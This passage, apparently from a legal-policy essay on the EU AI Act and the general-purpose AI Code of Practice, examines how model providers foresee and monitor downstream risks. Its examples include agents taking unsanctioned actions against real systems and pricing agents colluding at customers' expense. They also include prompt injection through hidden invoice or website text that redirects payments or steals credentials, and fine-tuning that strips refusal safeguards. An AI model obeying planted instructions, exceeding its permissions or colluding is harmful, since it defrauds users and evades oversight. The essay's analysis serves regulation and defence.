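Critics disagree about how much this matters. Earlier drafts separated "selected" systemic risks from "other" ones, which ALLAI thought treated fundamental rights as secondary. ALLAI welcomes the final text because it drops that distinction and includes risks to those rights in the ordinary identification process. Hacker and colleagues still consider the omission from the list of four a significant gap. A provider can identify discrimination or false information as a risk through the general process, but they doubt that providers and the AI Office will consider these risks in practice.

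Hallucination is the hardest case for Hacker and colleagues. ChatGPT once falsely connected a Norwegian man with the murder of children, but they would not call even such a serious harm a systemic risk if such errors remained exceptional. They are more concerned that large numbers of plausible falsehoods could erode trust in sources of information, including evidence used in court. The errors can also spread into specialised products. Hacker and colleagues cite a study by Magesh and colleagues that measured hallucination rates of 17% and 33% in legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters.

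The Code lists the tendency to hallucinate as a possible *source* of systemic risk, and "false content" as an example of a risk to consider. Providers must fully analyse the resulting risk only if it has the three essential characteristics. Hacker and colleagues therefore overstate the Code's position when they read it as recognising hallucination as a potential systemic risk that providers must assess.

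The link to high-impact capabilities is the difficult part, and it may depend on whether people trust newer models' rarer errors more. Suppose an older model answers 20 of every 100 medical questions wrongly, and users act on two of the wrong answers. If a newer model gets only five wrong but sounds so convincing that users act on three of them, it does more harm despite being more accurate. A provider that only counted errors would conclude that the risk had fallen. It would have to study how people use the answers to find the increase.

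If hallucination does not qualify as a systemic risk, much of the harm it causes falls outside the Act. Providers of high-risk systems must deal with it under Article 9, but many ordinary uses of chatbots are not high-risk.

The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter defend the focus on frontier risks. In a statement published with the European Commission's text, they call the link to the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of the Act's definition. They want the Commission to state in its enforcement priorities that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier. Their position is close to the level reading of "specific to", so they have a good legal argument.

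There are also practical arguments for a narrower list. A provider can test before release whether its model helps someone make a pathogen, whereas discrimination depends more on the product and the employer using it. The high-risk rules, data protection law and the Digital Services Act also protect fundamental rights. Hacker and colleagues acknowledge that a broader list would have made providers' costs harder to predict.

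But even where other laws apply, someone still needs to look at the overall effect. Each employer in the hiring example could comply with the high-risk rules and still have too few applicants to notice the bias. The case for frontier risks justifies making the four compulsory, but not stopping there, because the Code also requires signatories to search all five types and Article 3(65) expressly names fundamental rights. A provider may conclude that no fifth risk qualifies only after a proper search.

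### What providers' frameworks cover

These commitments bind only companies that signed the safety chapter. Kroet (2025) reported 26 early signatories on 1 August 2025, among them Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI. By September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Anthropic. Many are smaller companies to which the safety chapter may not apply.

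xAI signed the safety chapter alone and, according to TechInformed, accused the rest of the Code of "overreach". Meta declined to sign any of it, arguing that the Code restricts innovation. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

Some companies had frameworks before the Code existed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares company frameworks with the Code's process for identifying risks. It lists an OpenAI framework from April 2025 and an Anthropic one from May. Both companies have since published separate documents for legal compliance.

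OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the public summary of its framework under the Code. It covers exactly the four specified risks. OpenAI estimates probability and severity for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, and defines three tiers for each. It defines no tiers for manipulation and describes its approach to that risk as "exploratory". Since the Code requires both an estimate and tiers for every specified risk, OpenAI falls short on manipulation unless the unredacted version it gives the AI Office contains more.

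OpenAI's explanation is that many manipulation risks are best handled by measures such as monitoring after release, rather than by testing the model beforehand. That is plausible, because the damage depends so much on who uses the model and how widely. It also suggests that the Code's capability tiers work worst for manipulation, the specified risk that depends most directly on the population.

OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes, as one example, the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses "arising from a single incident". That threshold is poorly suited to harm that accumulates across many incidents. In the hiring example, the 10,000 lost shortlist places come from separate decisions by 2,000 employers, so no single incident would reach the threshold.

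The same document serves as OpenAI's framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which covers catastrophic risks. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to comply with the California law. Using one document for both laws saves work, but it may encourage companies to treat the EU's broader term, "systemic risk," as if it covered only catastrophic risks.

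Google instead adapted its existing framework. In September 2025, two months after the Code appeared, it added a capability level for manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), covers CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, and a combined category of AI research and misalignment. Google says it considers a wide range of risks and continues to look for other domains that could involve significant or severe harm, but it has not added a fifth domain. Other company policies deal with other risks.

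Google DeepMind's rule for accepting risk depends first on capability. If a model reaches none of the framework's capability levels, the company deems the risk acceptable regardless of how many people use the model, because the model should not be able to contribute substantially to severe harm. The company considers the scope of a model's deployment only when the model reaches a capability level for misuse.

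At that stage, Google also considers whether other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, in which case its own model probably adds little risk. This is reasonable for one company deciding on one release, but if five companies reason the same way, each may find its own contribution small while the combined risk grows.

Anthropic's Transparency Hub, updated in July 2026, describes a compliance framework that also covers the four specified risks and adds sabotage by AI to loss of control. The company also studies discrimination, election integrity and other effects on society, but lists them separately from that framework.

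None of these three companies' compliance frameworks, as published or described, includes a fifth risk or a method for estimating harm across the Union. Their full Model Reports may contain more. A signatory has to describe in its Model Report how it searched for risks of all five types, so the AI Office can ask why it excluded discrimination or false content.

The public usually cannot see the results of signatories' assessments, because signatories need to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. CSET criticises this limit for reducing public scrutiny. Google DeepMind does publish evaluation results in safety reports and summarises them in model cards, and its tests of Gemini 3 Pro included manipulation. But these reports follow the framework, so they concentrate on the domains it covers.

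Anthropic already collects some of the information a broader assessment would need. Its Economic Index uses millions of anonymised conversations to track how people use its models across the economy and how this may affect jobs. Similar data could help estimate how many people in the Union are exposed to a biased or misleading model, but Anthropic presents the index as economic research, separate from its work on systemic risk.

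## Foreseeing downstream integration and misuse

Usage data shows what people did with a provider's earlier models, but before releasing a new one, the provider has to consider products that other companies have not built yet and uses it will not choose or run. Lawyers usually deal with this uncertainty through foreseeability, which holds a company responsible for what a reasonable company in its position would have anticipated. The Act defines foreseeable misuse, but legislators wrote that definition for products.

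### Misuse without an intended purpose

Article 3(13) of the AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use of an AI system that departs from its intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. If the Rotterdam firm sells its product for ranking job applicants, an employer that uses it to choose which staff to dismiss is misusing it. The firm could have foreseen this because both tasks involve ranking people by their records. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to evaluate the risks of such misuse.

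This definition does not work for the Californian model. It covers only systems, and it measures misuse against a purpose that the provider has specified. A general-purpose model has no single purpose from which ranking people for dismissal could depart. MLex's *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* describes intended purpose as typical of product safety law but an odd fit even for general-purpose systems.

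Article 3(65) avoids the problem by referring to effects instead of uses. In the wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a risk can be systemic because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects", whether or not anyone used the model improperly. A provider that can foresee criminals writing convincing phishing emails with its model has to consider that effect, even if it cannot tell whether they will use a chatbot or a marketing tool. The provider also has to consider harm from proper use, as in the hiring example, where employers use the product as its maker intended and applicants with career breaks are still disadvantaged.

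The recitals extend this to changes that other people make. According to recital 110, a model's "access to tools" and "the potential to remove guardrails" influence systemic risk (European Commission). Downstream providers often add the tools, and modifiers may remove the guardrails. Under recital 114, the duties apply whether a provider offers its model alone or embedded in a product (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 114*). According to recital 111, the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer only after it is on the market (Mishcon de Reya). The legislators therefore expected that providers would not foresee everything, which is a good reason for a duty that continues after release.

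The Code does not define misuse, but it lists "inappropriate use" as a source of risk and gives the example of applications that do not match a model's capabilities or tendencies. Using a model that is poor at Maltese to translate a hospital's consent forms into Maltese would fit that description, whatever purpose the provider had in mind.

A provider that forbids certain uses in its terms to narrow its duty could reduce a risk, but the ban does not make those uses unforeseeable. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 take a similar approach to high-risk systems. Under them, a disclaimer does not keep a general-purpose system out of the high-risk class if the provider's other materials show that high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

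Under the amended Article 25(2), if someone else turns an AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider normally has to help the new provider comply. The original provider is exempt if it had clearly specified that the system should not be changed in that way. Article 55 has no equivalent exception for model providers.

### What the Code requires about integration

The second recital in the European Commission's text of the Code states that the safety chapter applies to models, not systems. It adds that providers should still consider, "as reasonably foreseeable", the system architecture, the other software into which a model may be integrated, and the computing resources available when the model runs.

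A system's architecture, its other software and its computing resources can all change what the same model does. The architecture may split a harmful task among several copies of the model, so that no copy receives enough of it to detect the harm. Other software may give the model access to a company's email or customer records. Computing resources determine how long the model can work and how many attempts it can make.

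Suppose a model finds a working attack on a program in 5% of attempts. Someone who makes 50 independent attempts and can check each result has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of finding at least one working attack. A provider that tested only single attempts would badly underestimate the danger.

The Code's rules on testing follow from this recital. Tests must match the model's expected context of use, for example by giving the model equivalent tools. The provider works out that context from the integrations planned or considered for its own model. It also looks at integrations in use for similar models, if it knows of them and cannot rule out that its own model will be used similarly. If businesses already use rival models to make payments, the Californian company should assume that they may use its model that way too.

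Providers have to test these integrations only if they know of them. This is a weakness, because a company that doesn't look at what others are building will have less to test. The Act's phrase "reasonably foreseeable" is stricter on an ordinary reading, since it covers what a reasonable provider would have found out. The Code narrows the gap somewhat by requiring signatories to gather information about more than their own models, such as through market analyses.

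A signatory's Model Report must explain the uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model and integrate it into systems (Measure 7.3). It must also describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions in which the signatory's reasons for accepting the risks would no longer hold (Measure 7.2).

These statements are most useful if they are specific enough to be proven false. A provider might assume that products built on its model will require a person to approve any payment above €1,000. If a popular product drops that step, the provider knows that it needs to review its assessment. An assumption that customers will act responsibly is almost impossible to check, but the Code does not rule out such assumptions.

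Measure 7.6 requires a signatory to update its report and repeat the full risk assessment when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its reasons for accepting the risks. Examples include a material change in the model's use or integrations, and access to additional tools. If the signatory makes the change itself, for instance by adding a payment tool to its API, it must finish both before offering the new version. If a customer makes the change, the signatory has a "reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of it, so the customer's product may already have been in use for months.

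A signatory must also carry out a regular update for its most capable models at least every six months, but it can skip the update if a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, what the model has access to and can act on) have not changed. On an ordinary reading, none of these includes the number of users. If the Californian model's users in the Union tripled while the products stayed the same, the company could skip the regular update. It would have to reassess the model only if it had grounds to think that the growth had undermined its earlier reasoning. Under a duty about the whole population, growth on that scale would be a sufficient reason by itself to reassess.

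### Whether the duty belongs upstream

It may seem unfair to make one company anticipate what thousands of others will do. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. The provider knows the model best.
2. One fix to the model reaches every product built on it.
3. No deployer sees the effects across all the products.

If these are true, the provider should have to look for downstream harm even when someone else would cause it directly.

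Gardhouse and colleagues support the first two premises. They write that model providers generally have more technical expertise than downstream companies. They also consider it more reliable to stop a model from producing prohibited content than to have each product's maker add its own safeguard. Model providers are also better placed to address misuse because they decide when to release a capability and who can use it.

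The objection to the first premise is that a provider can know a model without knowing what harm it will do in a particular setting. Gardhouse and colleagues accept this, arguing that a provider cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only from a certain combination of tools, architecture and surroundings.

The main example is an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business in the company's office. Claude lost money at first but did much better after Anthropic upgraded the models and added a second agent as "CEO". The same system then ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. This happened even though Anthropic knew the model as well as anyone could and had already tried it in the same job.

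Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the researchers could not have anticipated the creative methods customers used against Claude. That is probably true of the exact methods, but Anthropic's own staff had already talked Claude into steep discounts in the first trial, so it was foreseeable that other customers would try something similar. Much of the disagreement about foreseeability is about how specific a prediction has to be, and a provider can prepare for a type of manipulation without predicting the exact words people will use.

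The second premise has a drawback, because a restriction on the model also affects every legitimate user. Suppose a model receives a million questions about viruses in a month, 100 of them from people planning harm. A filter that stops 90% of the dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 2% of the others would block 90 dangerous questions and about 20,000 legitimate ones. That may be justified to prevent an engineered epidemic, but it would be clearly excessive for a minor harm. The Code encourages more precise methods that preserve beneficial biomedical uses, and suggests limiting access to vetted users. A firm that sells only to hospitals may also be able to judge its customers' questions better than the model provider can.

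The third premise shows that deployers cannot assess the total effect, but it doesn't follow that the provider can. If the provider sells through the cloud company, it may know how many requests its model answers but not that many of them come from hiring products. Gardhouse and colleagues call this a "many-hands problem", in which knowledge, control and responsibility are so divided that nobody has a complete view.

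The argument is therefore strongest for flaws and capabilities that many products share, especially if the possible harm is severe and depends little on context. It is much weaker for risks that arise from one firm's choices. Downstream firms also still need duties of their own, even when the model provider has one.

Lawmakers elsewhere are divided. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no developer of frontier models. The table shows when their provisions on assessing systemic risk apply, excluding provisions not tied to a particular stage.

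| When the assessment applies | Provisions |
|---|---|
| Upstream only (before release) | 6 |
| Downstream only (after release) | 5 |
| Both upstream and downstream | 13 |
| Across the whole lifecycle | 31 |

Fewer than a third of the risk-assessment provisions apply to a model before its release, and only 14 of the 19 with an upstream element apply to providers. The testing and verification provisions are split about evenly, with 43 for deployers and 40 for providers.

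These counts include guidance and bills that have not passed. Only the EU and South Korea have binding, economy-wide risk-assessment duties in force for providers. The counts are also poor evidence of where the duty works best, because Schwab and colleagues found that binding duties fall on those who were already regulated. A country with no frontier developer may regulate its banks' use of AI because it already supervises the banks.

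### An agent with untested tools

A firm in Tallinn builds an agent on the Californian model that reads invoices as they arrive by email and pays them through a banking tool. The Californian company has tested its model with a web browser and a code editor, but never with access to a bank account. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to pay a different account, and the agent sends the money there.

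Even without knowing this firm's plans, the provider could have known about the method. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which hidden instructions on a website led Google's Antigravity agent to steal login details and code. A provider can also now foresee that agents will sometimes exceed their instructions. Schwab and colleagues report that in ten evaluation runs, the UK AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

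The company could test the model with a simulated bank and train it to ignore instructions hidden in documents. It could also warn customers which types of tools it has not tested and offer them software to monitor their agents. None of this would completely solve the problem. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that filters and refusals work best against a single harmful request. An agent may do damage through a series of ordinary steps, such as reading an invoice, updating a supplier's details and making a payment.

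The model's tendency to obey hidden instructions is plausibly the provider's responsibility, because every product built on the model may inherit it. Although one stolen payment is not a systemic risk, the same weakness in thousands of products could be, especially if better models lead businesses to give agents more power. The Tallinn firm chose to let the agent pay any amount to any account without approval. Since paying invoices is not normally a high-risk use, the firm may have no duty under the Act to assess that choice. If the banking tool ignored a spending limit, its maker would be at fault. Gardhouse and colleagues note that makers of such tools are neither model providers nor system providers under the Act, so its rules barely apply to them.

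A provider can foresee even less when agents from different companies interact. Gardhouse and colleagues mention adaptive pricing software at German petrol stations, which researchers found had colluded to raise margins at customers' expense. This makes collusion between AI agents foreseeable in general. But the Californian company cannot test its model against every agent the model might interact with, and it does not control its rivals' models. The company could reasonably test whether its model tends to collude in a few simulated markets, but finding out what happens in real markets would require information from many companies.

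### A fine-tuned version without safeguards

Downstream modifiers sometimes remove a safeguard instead of adding a tool. Someone might train the Californian model to stop refusing dangerous requests by using a small set of examples that answer them. The modified version could then help users plan attacks.

The provider could hardly call this unforeseeable. Recital 110 mentions guardrails, and the Code requires safeguards that are sufficiently robust against "fine-tuning attacks", as well as tests of that robustness. In risk assessment, the Code's term "model" generally includes versions with few or no safeguards, so a signatory that assessed only the fully safeguarded version would leave out part of what the term covers.

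The provider's options depend on who controls the weights. If the modifier works through the provider's API, the provider can inspect the training examples and test the result before anyone uses it. It can also keep a separate filter that fine-tuning does not affect, and close the modifier's account. If the modifier has its own copy of the weights, only precautions built into the model beforehand will help. Refusal training may be fairly easy to undo. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data should be harder to undo, because an attacker would have to supply the missing knowledge.

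The original provider's responsibility does not seem to end when somebody else changes the model. Fine-tuning on this scale uses far too little compute to make the modifier a provider under the Commission's one-third criterion, so if the original provider were not responsible either, nobody would have to assess the altered model under Article 55. The Commission's reason for that criterion also supports this reading, because if very large modifications are the ones the original provider cannot foresee, it can often foresee the effects of smaller ones.

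A sensible boundary would separate abilities that a modifier uncovers from abilities it adds. If the Californian model could already help plan an attack and the fine-tuning only stopped it from refusing, the danger comes from a capability the provider built. But if the modifier used confidential laboratory records that the provider had never seen, the new skill comes largely from the modifier.

Foreseeability is hard to judge when fine-tuning brings out an ability that the provider's tests missed. The European Commission's text of the Code offers a usable standard, since it requires testers to match likely attackers. If a determined criminal could have drawn out the ability with known methods, the provider should have found it. If only a large government laboratory could have done so, the provider should have found it only if its scenarios should have included such an attacker.

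### An open model that cannot be recalled

Fine-tuning is hardest to control when anyone can download the weights. If a signatory finds a model's risks unacceptable, possible responses under the Code include withdrawing or recalling the model. The Act defines both terms only for AI systems. Recalling a system means trying to get it back, take it out of service or disable it, which is unrealistic for weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The provider can delete its download page, but other people can keep sharing their copies.

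Suppose the Californian company publishes its weights in January, and the following year a researcher discovers an easy way to use the model to attack hospital software. The company could not have known the method in January, but it could have known that people would remove the safeguards, that tools would improve, and that any later discovery would work on copies already in circulation. If it had offered the model only through an API, it could block requests that used the method. With open weights, its January assessment has to cover everything people might do with the copies for as long as they remain useful.

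Most of what the company can do therefore comes before publication. The Code suggests staged access, in which a provider at first withholds the weights. The company could offer the model through an API for six months, study the attempts at misuse and then decide whether to release the weights. It could also publish a less capable version. In either case, it should assess the risk of the model without safeguards, because an attacker can remove them. After publication, it can watch public forums and software repositories for signs of misuse, warn the people at risk and release a safer version, but it cannot make users of the old version switch.

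Holding back the weights also has drawbacks. A hospital may want to run a model on its own computers so that patient records never leave the building, and researchers often need the weights to study how a model works. Article 55 does not prohibit open release, so the provider has to weigh these benefits against the fact that it cannot undo a release.

Under the Code's definition, post-market monitoring ends when a model is no longer available on the market. Read literally, this would let a company remove its download page and stop monitoring while thousands of copies remained in use. Article 55 sets no such end date, and it covers risks from a model's use.

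Even so, a provider cannot control copies it cannot reach, and it would be unreasonable to hold it responsible for every later misuse. But it chose a release it could not undo, so its lack of control afterwards does not excuse a poor assessment beforehand. It should remain responsible for dangers it could have foreseen in January, however much later they appear. If it learns of a new danger, it should warn hospitals and other likely targets, even if it stopped offering the model long ago.

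## Information passing between model providers and downstream operators

A provider can assess a model's effects across the Union only if information moves along the value chain in both directions. For example, to warn hospitals about a dangerous model, a provider has to know which hospitals use it. Often it does not, because one company built the hospitals' software and another sold access to the model. The hospitals may not know whose model they rely on, or what its developer found when testing it.

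*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the main actors in the AI supply chain into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. The Act requires model providers to inform integrators, and it will require deployers of high-risk systems to inform the firms that built them, but it does not require anyone to report back to the model provider.

### What a downstream provider receives

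Under Article 53(1)(b), which the European Commission's *Article 53* page gives in its current form, model providers must make information available to companies that intend to build the model into an AI system, and keep it up to date, unless the model is free and open-source and carries no systemic risk. The information must give those companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum contents:

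- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of system it suits;
- the licence, acceptable use policy, release date and methods of distribution;
- the architecture, the number of parameters, and the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs;
- how the model works with outside hardware and software, and what a firm needs to integrate it;
- the type and origin of the data for training, testing and validation, and how the provider curated it.

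With this information, the Rotterdam firm can connect the model to its CV-ranking product. But the firm cannot tell whether the model gives lower scores to applicants with career breaks, because the list has no entry for test results or known faults. The AI Office can ask for much more. The table compares Annex XII with Annex XI, which covers the documentation for the authorities (as reproduced by Osborne Clarke), and with the Model Report that signatories of the Code send to the AI Office.

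| Information | Downstream provider's minimum | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, licence, use policy, formats | Yes | Yes |
| Type and origin of training data | Yes | Yes, in more detail |
| Methods for detecting bias in the data | Not listed | Yes |
| Training compute and energy use | Not listed | Yes |
| Evaluation results and adversarial testing | Not listed | Yes |
| Limits of the safeguards | Not listed | Yes, in the Model Report |
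| Assumptions about how others will integrate the model | Not listed | Yes, in the Model Report |

The AI Office can learn how the model's Californian provider looked for bias, but the firm that builds a hiring product on the model has no express right to that information.

The firm does have an argument, because Annex XII is only a minimum and the general duty in Article 53 covers "limitations". If the Californian company has measured a five-percentage-point gap in shortlisting, a firm that doesn't know about it can hardly have a good understanding of the model's limitations. The company might reply that Article 53 protects trade secrets, but that defence is stronger for a training method than for a fault. A bigger weakness in the firm's argument is that Article 53 does not require the company to look for the gap.

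In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council of the EU specified that when someone else turns a provider's AI system into a high-risk one, the help the provider owes includes information about "known limitations and failure modes" and access for testing. This wording is clearer than that of Annex XII, but it covers providers of systems rather than models. The legislators made no similar change to Annex XII, although far more firms build on a general-purpose model than convert somebody else's product.

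The Code's transparency chapter combines the two annexes in one form, which marks each entry as meant for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. Signatories also commit to giving downstream providers further information they need on request, normally within 14 days. Neither Meta nor xAI signed that chapter, so firms that build on their models can rely on Article 53 but not on the 14-day deadline. A firm that receives too little information can complain to the European Commission, whose *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains how.

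Article 53(1)(b) requires model providers to give information directly only to "providers of AI systems". That excludes deployers such as the Spanish supermarket chain, which depend on whatever the Rotterdam firm passes on. It also excludes downstream modifiers that publish an altered model without building a system, although they may be the most likely to disturb a safeguard unknowingly.

### Findings that stay in the Model Report

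No measure in the Code's safety chapter commits a signatory to sharing its Model Report with the companies that build on the model, though much of the report would be useful to them. According to the European Commission's text of the Code, the report describes the limits of each safety measure and how the model's versions differ in risk. It includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It also outlines how the signatory intends to develop the model over the next six months, which would help a firm decide whether to build a product on it.

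There are good reasons to keep parts of the report confidential. A precise account of how to get past a filter would help attackers, and thousands of downstream firms could not keep it secret. But these reasons don't apply to the whole report. Suppose the Californian company's report relies on the assumption that a person will approve every payment above €1,000. The Tallinn firm's invoice agent makes that assumption false. If the firm knew about the assumption, it could correct the error in one email, and sharing the assumption with the firm would help an attacker very little.

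The Code comes closest to such an exchange in a recital, where signatories "recognise the importance of cooperation" with licensees, downstream modifiers and downstream providers. The recital mentions agreements to share information relevant to systemic risk but does not commit anyone to making them. The Code's optional safety measures also include offering other companies tools to reduce the risks.

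### Written agreements for high-risk systems

Article 25(4) gives makers of high-risk systems a stronger position. It requires them and any third party that supplies a component to agree in writing on the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the maker needs to comply with the Act. The July 2026 amendment added "AI model" to the list of components, which removed any doubt that the Californian company is such a supplier. The Rotterdam firm must show that its hiring product meets the Act's accuracy and bias requirements, so it could use this provision to ask for relevant test results that Annex XII leaves out.

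The duty is harder to apply when a developer publishes its model's weights. The exemption for free and open-source components does not extend to general-purpose models, according to the text on Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* page. Read literally, the text requires the developer to have a written agreement with every high-risk system maker that downloads the weights. A licence might serve as the agreement, but a standard licence is unlikely to cover in much detail what a particular hiring product needs.

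If the Rotterdam firm buys access through a cloud company, it is also unclear whether the cloud company or the developer is the "third party that supplies" the model. The firm's contract is with the cloud company, which may be unable to answer the firm's questions because the developer has the knowledge about the model.

The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements. The sentence that allows this still refers only to "tools, services, components or processes" because the amendment did not add AI models to it. A court would probably treat a model as a component, but the gap is awkward because small firms most need help bargaining over models. Article 25(5) also appears to contain a drafting error. It protects trade secrets under paragraphs 2 and 3, but paragraph 3 requires no disclosure, so the legislators presumably meant paragraphs 2 and 4.

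Article 25(4) is meant to help the maker of the high-risk system comply. The parties can agree that the maker will send information back to the model provider, but they don't have to. The provision will matter only once the high-risk rules apply, which Gardhouse and colleagues date to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

### Where reports of harm stop

Deployers also pass information back to providers. Article 26(5) requires deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them and, where relevant, inform the provider. A deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and stop using it. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then the distributor and the authorities.

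"Provider" here almost certainly means the company that made the system, because Article 26(5) is about a system and its instructions for use, and it mentions the provider alongside the distributor, a role that exists only for systems. The European Union's definition also covers model providers, so one could argue that the supermarket chain must contact the model's developer in California as well, but few employers could name the developer of the model inside their hiring software.

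The duty also depends on the deployer noticing a problem. In the earlier hiring example, no single employer has enough applicants to notice the shortfall on its shortlist, so all 2,000 could comply with Article 26(5) without reporting anything.

The Rotterdam firm is the first company in the chain with both the data and a legal duty to look at it. Article 72 requires it to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on how its product performs throughout its lifetime, including data from deployers. With results from all 2,000 employers, the shortfall would be obvious.

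If the firm finds the bias and closes the gap by changing its instructions to the model, it has no duty to tell the Californian company, and every other hiring product built on the model keeps the fault. If the bias breached equality law, the firm must also report a serious incident to the national authority under Article 73, but even then it does not have to tell the company. Article 72 mentions analysing a system's interaction with "other AI systems", but a model is not a system under the Act, so this does not clearly cover the model inside the firm's own product.

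The Act thus requires the model provider to keep track of serious incidents (Article 55(1)(c)) without giving it the means to do so. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system*, and most systems belong to other companies. Those companies report to the authorities, which inform the Commission, so the AI Office may learn of an incident before the model provider does.

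Downstream firms often contact their model provider to get a fault fixed, since a support request is quicker than adding instructions for every error the model makes. But a firm that has already worked around a fault gains little from reporting it, and a report could look like an admission that its product harmed someone. The report might also reveal how the product works to a provider that sells, or may soon sell, a competing one. Providers are therefore more likely to hear about faults their customers cannot work around than about those they can, regardless of which do more harm.

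### The Code's substitutes

Signatories of the Code make up for the missing duty by looking for information themselves. Measure 3.5 commits them to "appropriate" monitoring of a model's capabilities, tendencies and effects after release. They must consider eleven example methods but can choose others. The table groups the eleven methods by where the information comes from.

| Source of information | Example methods in Measure 3.5 |
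|---|---|
| People who choose to report | End-user feedback; anonymous reporting channels; incident forms; bug bounties |
| Outside testing and research | Community evaluations and leaderboards; support for scientific study |
| People affected | Frequent dialogue with stakeholders |
| Public sources and breaches of terms | Monitoring of software repositories, known malware, forums and social media; information about breaches of use restrictions and the incidents that follow |
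| The provider's own records | Privacy-preserving logging and analysis of inputs and outputs; monitoring of features outsiders cannot see, such as hidden reasoning |

The last group can show the provider a pattern that nobody else has noticed, but only if the provider runs the model or receives the records. Most of the others depend on someone noticing a harm and connecting it to the model, and a job applicant who never hears back after sending a CV can't do either.

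Measure 3.5 is firmer when a signatory offers or uses systems built on its own model. The signatory must then monitor the model as part of those systems. The Californian company therefore has to monitor the model in its own chatbot but has more freedom about the Rotterdam firm's product. The stricter duty applies where the company can easily observe its model, rather than where harm is likely.

Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. Independent evaluation provides a check on the provider's own findings and can reveal errors a model makes, but not how many products repeat them, which would require access to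 those products or their users.

For serious incidents, Measure 9.1 adds police and media reports, research papers and incident databases to the sources a signatory reviews. It also commits signatories to making reporting easier for downstream firms, users and others by telling them about direct reporting channels "if available", so a signatory without such a channel has nothing to tell them. According to a recital, information about the lead-up to an incident is often dispersed, and companies may overwrite or lose it before the provider hears of the event.

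Under Measure 10.1, a signatory keeps a detailed description of how its model is integrated into AI systems, "insofar as the Signatory is aware". This qualifier reasonably spares companies from having to describe products they have never heard of, but it also gives them an incentive not to ask. A provider with 10,000 business customers could comply whether it had surveyed all of them or had a file on only 12.

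The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. If a signatory sells most of its access through resellers and has arranged to learn nothing from them, its monitoring is hardly suitable for assessing risks from the model's use. That argument would be difficult to win against a company that had made some effort to monitor use, because neither the Act nor the Code sets a minimum share of use that monitoring must cover.

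### What the provider can see through each channel

How much a provider could learn depends largely on how it sells the model. The table shows what providers can usually learn, though individual contracts can let them learn more.

| Channel | What the provider can usually see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Its own app | Conversations, number of users, complaints | What users do afterwards |
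| Its own API | Requests and answers for a limited time, the customer's account | The finished product and its number of users |
| A cloud reseller | Sales figures and whatever the contract provides | Conversations and often customers' names |
| A customer whose data it does not retain | Volume, and alerts from automatic filters | Past conversations, if a problem emerges later |
| Downloaded weights | Download counts and public reports | Almost all use |

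The legislators recognised this difference when explaining the ban on "nudification" tools. Recital 12 of the Omnibus, on the page *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, suggests that providers could track and report misuse if they keep effective control over a system, "for instance through a platform or a web interface". For corrective measures, the recital takes account of how the provider released the system, including as open source. Article 55 makes no such distinction, so a provider owes the same duty whichever channel it uses.

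The data terms that companies offer customers limit what developers can see of how their models are used. In 2025, OpenAI normally kept API inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to check for abuse, and offered approved customers zero retention. Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, a service that sells access to many companies' models, stated that the model providers had no access to customers' prompts or the answers. Businesses value these promises, and a bank or hospital might not use a model without them.

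A model provider that can see an API customer's conversations may still not know how the outputs are used. It may see a request to rank ten CVs, but not whether a recruiter reads the ranking or software automatically rejects the bottom nine. With agents, the model may send an instruction to a tool that another company runs, and the damage may occur there. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the existing gaps in information between model providers, system providers and deployers.

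Published studies show what providers can learn about usage when they do have the data. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used automated tools to classify about a million conversations without any person reading them, and found that around 6% concerned health, fitness, beauty or self-care. The study covered consumer accounts, not the products other firms build on OpenAI's models.

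Downstream products may be used differently from a provider's own chatbot. When Anthropic included its API in its Economic Index in September 2025, it found that API customers handed over whole tasks about 77% of the time, compared with roughly half in its chatbot. A provider that extrapolated from the chatbot would have underestimated how often nobody was working alongside the model to catch mistakes.

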